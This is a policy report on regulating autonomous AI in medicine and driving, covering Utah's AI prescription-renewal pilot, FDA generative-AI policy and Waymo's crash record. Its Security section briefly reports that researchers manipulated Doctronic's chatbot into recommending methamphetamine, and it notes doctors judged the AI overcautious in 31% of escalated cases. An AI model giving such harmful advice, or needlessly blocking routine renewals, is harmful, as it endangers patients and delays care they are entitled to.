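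Eye screening is one of the better-tested uses of medical AI. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites an evaluation in which another system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral among 30,405 consecutive screenings in England's national program. The same paper cites a randomized trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye exam to 100%. That trial tested the main argument for removing the clinician, that more patients get examined.

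According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is used in more than 1,000 clinics by its maker's count. The maker also accepts liability by contract for the software's diagnoses, which the review calls exceptional. This gives the company a financial reason to find out about missed cases. It also lets an injured patient hold the company responsible, although a family doctor who ignored a referral would presumably still be liable for that.

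### Generative AI

IDx-DR gives one of two answers about one disease, so 819 patients were enough to estimate its error rates fairly well. A language model that answers any medical question can give many more answers. To test it on 100 diseases to the standard of the IDx-DR trial, with 149 patients for each, researchers would need about 15,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses. Even that test would not show how the model responds when a patient describes the symptoms badly.

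The difficulty comes more from the range of outputs than from the technology. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reported a 510(k) clearance for a program built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The program only marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, so evaluators can compare its marks with those of radiologists.

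On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm an error could do. IDx-DR would score fairly high on independence but lower on harm. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks about testing a device's competencies before sale, which resembles how medical boards examine doctors. Boards test a candidate on a few hundred questions and trust the candidate to handle the rest, because they have long experience of how people who pass such exams go on to perform. Regulators have much less experience of this kind with language models.

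Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. The statistical case for this is strong when errors are rare. If a device makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 819 patients has only an 8% chance of including one, while a million uses would produce about 100. But somebody has to recognize those mistakes, and the first patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The approach is easier to defend for diseases that progress slowly, where doctors have time to correct a mistake, than for emergencies.

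The FDA has begun a version of this trade for digital devices that help patients manage chronic diseases. In a pilot program called TEMPO, makers can ask the FDA not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorization while they collect data on how their devices perform. The agency plans to admit up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas and chose the glucose monitor company Dexcom as the first. Utah has used a state waiver in a similar way to let AI renew prescriptions.

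The discussion paper does not change any rules. The FDA describes it in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a request for early comments, not draft guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

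## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

The FDA required evidence from a trial before IDx could sell its eye-screening software. Utah is instead collecting evidence on an AI system for prescription renewals while patients use it. Under this approach, called staged release, doctors check every decision at first, and the system is allowed to act with fewer checks as evidence builds up. The state announced the program in January 2026. Seven months later, a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

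The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The system looks up their prescriptions in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in their health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

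### What the state waived

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces them agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite its title, commits the state's licensing division not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's AI renews a prescription. The division also waives parts of the telehealth law and will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Patients keep their right to sue.

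The waiver covers about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, because the list includes the blood thinner apixaban, and the memorandum proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before they get more of it.

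### When the doctors step back

Under the signed agreement, doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after the pharmacy received it. They would then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later changed the first count. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. This improves on the old rule, under which nearly all of the 250 patients could have been taking blood pressure pills, and blood thinners would have advanced based on those results. But the groups may still be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts more than 30 medicines in one cardiovascular class, so a rarely used one could advance almost untested.

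The Office decides whether a group moves to the second phase. Under the agreement, it must consider how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with the AI, and how many renewals reach the pharmacy, but there is no pass mark for any of these. Later agreements in Utah do set pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce has published those for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives those for Nolla Health, whose AI may prescribe acne treatment to new patients.

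| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors review before the patient gets the drug | 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | A random monthly sample | 10% a month, plus all escalations and side effects |
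| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |
| Limit on harm | No figure in the agreement | None published | No serious adverse events |

Legion's first pass mark allows four disagreements in 250 requests. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 4%. Nolla's requirement that no serious adverse events occur is a useful addition, but finding none in 100 patients shows only that the rate is below about 3%.

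### What 250 renewals can show

If doctors reviewed 250 Doctronic renewals and found no serious errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the serious error rate. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 patients each renewed one drug every 90 days, the system would handle about 80,000 renewals a year. An error rate of 1.2% would then mean about 960 serious errors a year.

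| Reviewed renewals with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a year that this allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 960 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | about 190 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 |

If doctors reviewed 10% of 80,000 renewals a year, they would check 8,000 annually and need almost four years to reach 30,000. If they reviewed 5%, they would need seven and a half years. If the system made eight serious errors in a year, a 10% sample would have about a 43% chance of missing all of them.

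The state could use doctors' time better by having them review a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs. The drug list includes vitamin D and stool softeners, which hardly need checking. If blood thinners make up less than a tenth of renewals, doctors could keep reviewing every blood thinner renewal for years and still do less work than if they sampled a tenth of all renewals.

### What agreement with doctors measures

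Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI chose the same main diagnosis as the doctor in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The company's own scientists wrote the study, and nobody had independently reviewed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The study also tested how the AI handled new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient already takes still suits them.

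TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They thought the AI was overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. If the doctors were right, the AI was too quick to recommend renewal in about six of every 100 requests and too cautious in about nine.

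The state also reported a higher figure of 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that when the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and the 97% counts every renewal that either doctor approved. This method favors the AI because a second doctor could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but no second doctor reviewed the cases that the first had approved, some of which a second doctor might have questioned. Legion would fail its own test with either figure, while Nolla would fail with 91% and pass with 97%.

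These doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. Even with better reviewers, agreement is a flawed benchmark, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asks a patient on blood thinners about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor may see no warning signs in the record and approve the renewal too. The case then counts as a success because the two agreed, even though both were wrong.

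Agreement can also be high because most renewals are safe. An AI that approved every request would usually be right but would miss every dangerous case. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a June letter that agreement rates alone do not show a tool is safe to use independently. It wanted evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems, and warned that doctors may trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

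But a disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous error. Doctronic rated the disputed cases by medical risk, and early in the pilot it rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Rating severity is good practice, but someone outside the company should do it.

A more direct test would use actors or scripted patients, each with a reason the AI should refuse. If the AI caught the problem in all 300 such cases, the state could conclude that it misses fewer than 1% of problems like those in the scripts. This would take far less time than waiting for 300 dangerous requests to arrive by chance, and it would test the AI's questions as well as its decisions.

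### Patients who run out of medicine

The main argument for the pilot is that delay also harms people. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including the cost of the drug. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so on these figures its share would be roughly 375 deaths a year.

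AI renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. They do not make drugs cheaper, and people who miss their pills may be sicker or poorer in ways that a renewal won't fix. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without a doctor's approval. In the spring, the Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases. Putting safety first is sensible, but the state may have to decide whether to accept more risk before it knows how much patients benefit.

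How much a patient gains from an AI renewal depends on what they would otherwise do. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them might go without their medicine. A patient with a family doctor gives up less convenience by waiting, and the doctor might notice that something has changed. But according to the memorandum, many clinics send renewals to a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited review. If so, Doctronic should be compared with that clinician rather than with a doctor who carefully reassesses each patient. The state could make this comparison by mixing renewals from ordinary clinics with Doctronic's and asking independent doctors to judge them without knowing which were which.

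### The licensing board's objections

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

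The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was checking every renewal, and that the Office could cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would happen once doctors stopped checking. The two sides have since set up a working group.

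The state tightened the rules. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list of eligible drugs. For blood thinners, the Office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before every refill and that patients see a doctor after about 90 days, then twice a year. It also wanted Doctronic to delete the claim in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Companies in the program must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

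The Office was more lenient about medical records. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient received, but not a recent blood test or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The memorandum acknowledges that such information matters most for chronic conditions, the pilot's main target. Still, it recommends that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor. Requiring the free visit seems a small enough burden, at least for the riskier drugs.

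Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but that does not answer Smith's point about ulcers.

### Security

Security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and found that flaws remained after they warned the company, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The Office replied that the Utah system has some separate safeguards that make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard limits prevent it from dispensing controlled substances.

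The fixed drug list is a strong defense because no message can add methamphetamine to it. A likelier problem is a patient who wants a quick renewal and denies having symptoms. He could also lie to a doctor, but a doctor on a video call may notice that he looks ill.

### Where the trial stands, and who is copying it

In July, Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon. The pilot's 12-month term ended in October. According to the Office's published answers, continuing it would require a new decision, but the answers don't record one. By early December, there was no public report that any group of drugs had reached the second phase. The pilot has therefore produced evidence about an AI that recommends renewals to doctors, but not yet about one that renews prescriptions without them.

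It is also unsettled whether Utah can authorize AI renewals without federal approval. The state and Doctronic regard renewals as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a New England Journal of Medicine article arguing that the chatbot is probably a medical device, which would put it under the FDA's authority. The FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot and had not intervened in the trial by July.

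Other states are moving in the same direction. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and many such bills use a template from the Cicero Institute. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the bill also requires authorization under state law, so a state could still require a doctor to decide on every prescription.

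## California's driverless permits and Waymo's crash record

California has withdrawn human drivers from cars in stages, much as Utah planned to withdraw doctors from prescription renewals. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone through every stage. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas, three of them outside California. That is enough driving to measure how often the cars injure people, but not enough to establish whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

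### Four steps and two agencies

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies, decides whether the car may carry paying passengers.

| Step | Agency | What the company may do | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Test with a trained person ready to take over | Insurance, driver training, crash reports |
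| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles of earlier testing, a link to remote staff, a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
| Deployment | DMV | Operate outside a test program | 50,000 miles of driverless testing |
| Paid driverless rides | Utilities commission | Charge passengers | A DMV deployment permit, a carrier permit, a passenger safety plan, regular data reports |

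The commission also runs pilot programs in which companies may carry passengers but not charge them. After the DMV approved a new Waymo vehicle, the Ojai, and a larger territory, Waymo had to seek the commission's approval again, this time for an updated passenger safety plan, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026).

The DMV's published criteria for moving up a step do not include a maximum crash rate. The mileage requirements date from 2026. Before then, companies reported their crashes and described their testing, and officials judged whether the vehicles seemed safe.

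### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but Cruise lost that permission within three months.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Hawkins (2023), in *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles*. She survived with severe injuries.

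Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the employees had shown a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging.

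On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and the misrepresentation of safety information. The commission also suspended Cruise's permission, and the company soon paused driverless operations nationwide. Hawkins reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the video. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, and the driverless service never reopened.

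The DMV could justify this without a crash rate. One terrible crash in roughly five million driverless miles is weak evidence about how Cruise's cars compare with human drivers, but it exposed a fault that every car in the fleet shared. When Cruise recalled the software, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Regulators also get most of their evidence from the company, so if it hides the worst part of one crash, they have reason to doubt everything else it has told them.

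### The 2026 rules

California's DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 and adopted them on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes. A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe enough. It must report system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and miles traveled. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

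The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather. These limits are a useful alternative to suspension, because a regulator whose only serious penalty would close a business may wait too long to use it. Police officers have no driver to ticket, but they can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

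Heavy trucks are eligible for permits for the first time but need 500,000 test miles per phase. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that trucks of 10,001 pounds or more were previously ineligible, though driverless trucking had advanced in states such as Texas.

An ordinary American drives about 50,000 miles in four years, which is too short a distance to prove much about safety. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, put the US rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50,000 miles would produce an average of 0.04 injuries. Even a car that injured people ten times as often as human drivers do would have a 68% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone. The 50,000-mile requirement can identify an extremely unsafe car and gives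 engineers time to find problems, but the safety case has to supply nearly all the evidence about serious crashes.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

By the rule of three, the distance needed for 95% confidence is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles.

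Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars' death rate was probably no worse than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require far more driving. At 95% confidence, the statistical uncertainty in a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96√*x*, which is a fifth of *x* when *x* is about 96. Cars with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause that many deaths.

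If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect, which helps Waymo.

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. A post on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepted their conclusion but questioned the size of the fleet. By the post's calculation, 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

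Waymo's fleet lies between these two. In March 2026, about 3,000 vehicles were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would take about 42 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 20,000 driving the same distance per vehicle would take about six years.

No company could have assembled a fleet of that size just for testing, so the miles came after permission. Kalra and Paddock expected this and recommended other kinds of evidence, including simulation, along with pilot programs and rules that officials would revise as they learned more.

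### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table are calculated from the reductions it reports through June 2026. The intervals include the uncertainty in Waymo's crash counts, calculated with the standard exact Poisson method, but not the uncertainty in the human estimate.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
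| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large for chance to explain. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and 15 with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers.

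The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes, probably in part because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published the method in peer-reviewed papers. Their study of the first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. A second study, of 56.7 million miles, divided crashes by type and found the largest reduction in collisions at intersections.

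*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all driverless operators that report to the federal government with the mix for human drivers. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but it doesn't account for miles driven, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often.

### The human benchmark

Human crash rates vary so much from place to place that the choice of benchmark could change the result. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where it drives, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo drove only in Phoenix, it would look more than three times as safe when compared with San Francisco drivers as when compared with Phoenix drivers.

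To estimate a human crash rate for comparison, Waymo's researchers start with police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and the types of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They cannot adjust for the time of day, because the available mileage figures are annual averages.

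People also fail to report many crashes, while driverless operators must report every crash that involves an alleged injury. Waymo's researchers assume that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police, and they raise the benchmark to include them. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% lower. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments are not adjusted this way, so they probably understate human crashes slightly.

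Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so vehicle age explains very little of the gap.

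A more demanding critic could object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, when a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober driver wants to know how the Waymo compares with a sober driver. Waymo reasonably replies that its figures measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

A different benchmark would probably not reverse the result, though. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that drunk driving is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If 41% of the 58 expected serious crashes disappeared, 34 would remain, compared with Waymo's three.

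Other critics point out that the cars sometimes travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Waymo answers that its counts include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries did, which is good evidence that empty cars do not explain the drop in injuries.

Some safety advocates have called the data incomplete. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's driving may have contributed, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. That makes the comparison fair, but a car that often caused other vehicles to swerve into each other would look safer than it was. Waymo publishes its crash list, and outsiders can check its arithmetic against federal records. Those records still depend on operators to report crashes truthfully, which Cruise did not do.

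### What nobody can yet say about deaths

Human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper confidence bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. Waymo was less than 4 million miles, or about a week of driving for its fleet, short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

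But Waymo's record does include deaths. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving a driverless car. A speeding driver hit several vehicles waiting in traffic, including an empty Waymo. Counting one death raises the upper bound to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and counting two raises it to 2.3. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

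A crash counts even if the Waymo was standing still, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. Leaving out only Waymo's blameless crashes would bias the comparison in its favor.

The national death rate counts each death once, while Waymo's method counts each vehicle in a crash. Since a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, human drivers covering Waymo's distance might be involved in four or five fatal crashes, even though only about three people would die. Comparing Waymo's fatal crashes with the national death rate without correcting for this makes Waymo look worse than it is. The national rate also covers freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city driving.

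The drop in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, since many of the same crashes cause both injuries and deaths. In simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a driverless car could prevent most ordinary fatal crashes and still have a fault that kills people in a situation human drivers handle easily. The serious-injury figures cannot rule out such a fault if the situation is rare enough.

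Another fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period these figures cover. A vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an unoccupied Waymo, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). The Cruise crash began in much the same way. With so few deaths, investigators can learn more by examining how the car responded in each crash than by calculating a rate.

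### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving on too soon.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, explains why some Waymo cars drove past school buses after stopping for them. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove past it.

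Waymo learned of 12 citations related to its vehicles illegally passing school buses between September 25 and November 14. It finished installing a fix on November 17. In December, it formally recalled the software, which had run on 3,067 vehicles. None of the incidents had led to a collision. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent fixes were enough.

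The failures continued after the fix. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This failure differed in kind from the one in the recall report, and better prediction software would not have prevented it. An evaluator therefore has to test the remote staff along with the car. California's new rules require remote assistants to hold a driver's license, but not a special permit.

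In November 2026, federal regulators began investigating whether the recall had worked. They said most of the incidents they identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving while a student was crossing in front of it. Atlanta's schools had recorded six.

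Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes summer vacation, when few school buses run. Some violations also don't lead to citations, including the first failure that Waymo traced to the August release.

None of these incidents appears in Waymo's injury statistics, because nobody was hurt. Even if a car had hit a child, one more serious crash would have changed the overall reduction only from 95% to 93%. Errors per million miles is a poor measure here because most miles contain no stopped school bus. It would be better to divide the errors by the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet. If they met 1,000 and illegally passed 20, the 2% failure rate would be alarming however few crashes they had elsewhere.

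Human drivers also set a very low standard here. In the January incident, six vehicles passed the bus: one Waymo and five driven by people. A human benchmark might therefore excuse Waymo's behavior, and its safety board did consider how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall. But an absolute limit makes more sense when the rule is simple and the potential victims are children, and the law requires drivers to stop regardless of how many others don't.

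### Adding up miles across software versions

The 271.3 million miles cover many software versions and more than one generation of hardware. Waymo argues that splitting the total would leave too few miles in each part to draw conclusions. It also notes that researchers routinely combine several manufacturers' systems in studies of technologies such as automatic braking, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown.

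This is a good way to judge whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but a less good way to decide whether next month's software is safe. The August release introduced the school-bus fault, so the millions of miles driven with earlier versions could not have revealed it. Regulators who treated those miles as evidence about the new version would be assuming that the update had broken nothing.

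Starting again at zero with each release, however, would make some measurements impossible. Suppose a release stays in service for eight weeks and the fleet drives 32 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 120 injury crashes, seven serious ones and 0.35 deaths. Waymo could tell within weeks if a release was getting into injury crashes as often as human drivers do, but it would almost always replace the release before learning anything about its death rate.

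An old fault can also survive many updates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The affected software dated from March 2022 to April 2026. Neither millions of miles in dry weather nor the switch from one version to the next did much to test for this fault.

New operating conditions raise the same difficulty. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too little on freeways. In June 2026, NHTSA warned in a recall notice that Waymo's cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. On November 30, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered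 closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

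## British and United Nations rules for approving self-driving vehicles

US federal regulators dealt with Waymo's faults through investigations and recalls, after its cars had begun carrying passengers. California issues permits, but federal law lets manufacturers certify that their own new vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, can order a recall if a vehicle later proves unsafe. Britain, the European Union and many countries elsewhere instead require a government authority to approve a vehicle first. In June 2026, a United Nations forum agreed on international rules for driverless vehicles that fit this approach.

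| | Britain | UN Regulation | US federal law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certifier | The transport secretary | A national approval authority | The maker |
| Standard of driving | A careful and competent human driver | A competent and careful human driver | None yet |
| Maximum crash rate | None | None | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Parliament has yet to approve the safety principles | Could enter into force at the end of January 2027 | In force |

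### Self-certification in the United States

The US federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how well software drives. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully certify that a car meets the standards even if it runs red lights, although NHTSA could then order a recall.

NHTSA wants to fill this gap. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency plans to identify the driving skills a driverless vehicle needs and write tests for them before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Companies that certify their own vehicles need this certainty because they can't reliably do so against a standard that depends on someone else's judgment.

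The disadvantage of fixed tests is that developers know what is in them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer of driverless cars could get a misleading result without cheating, because if the test uses a school bus on a straight, dry road, engineers will work hardest on that situation.

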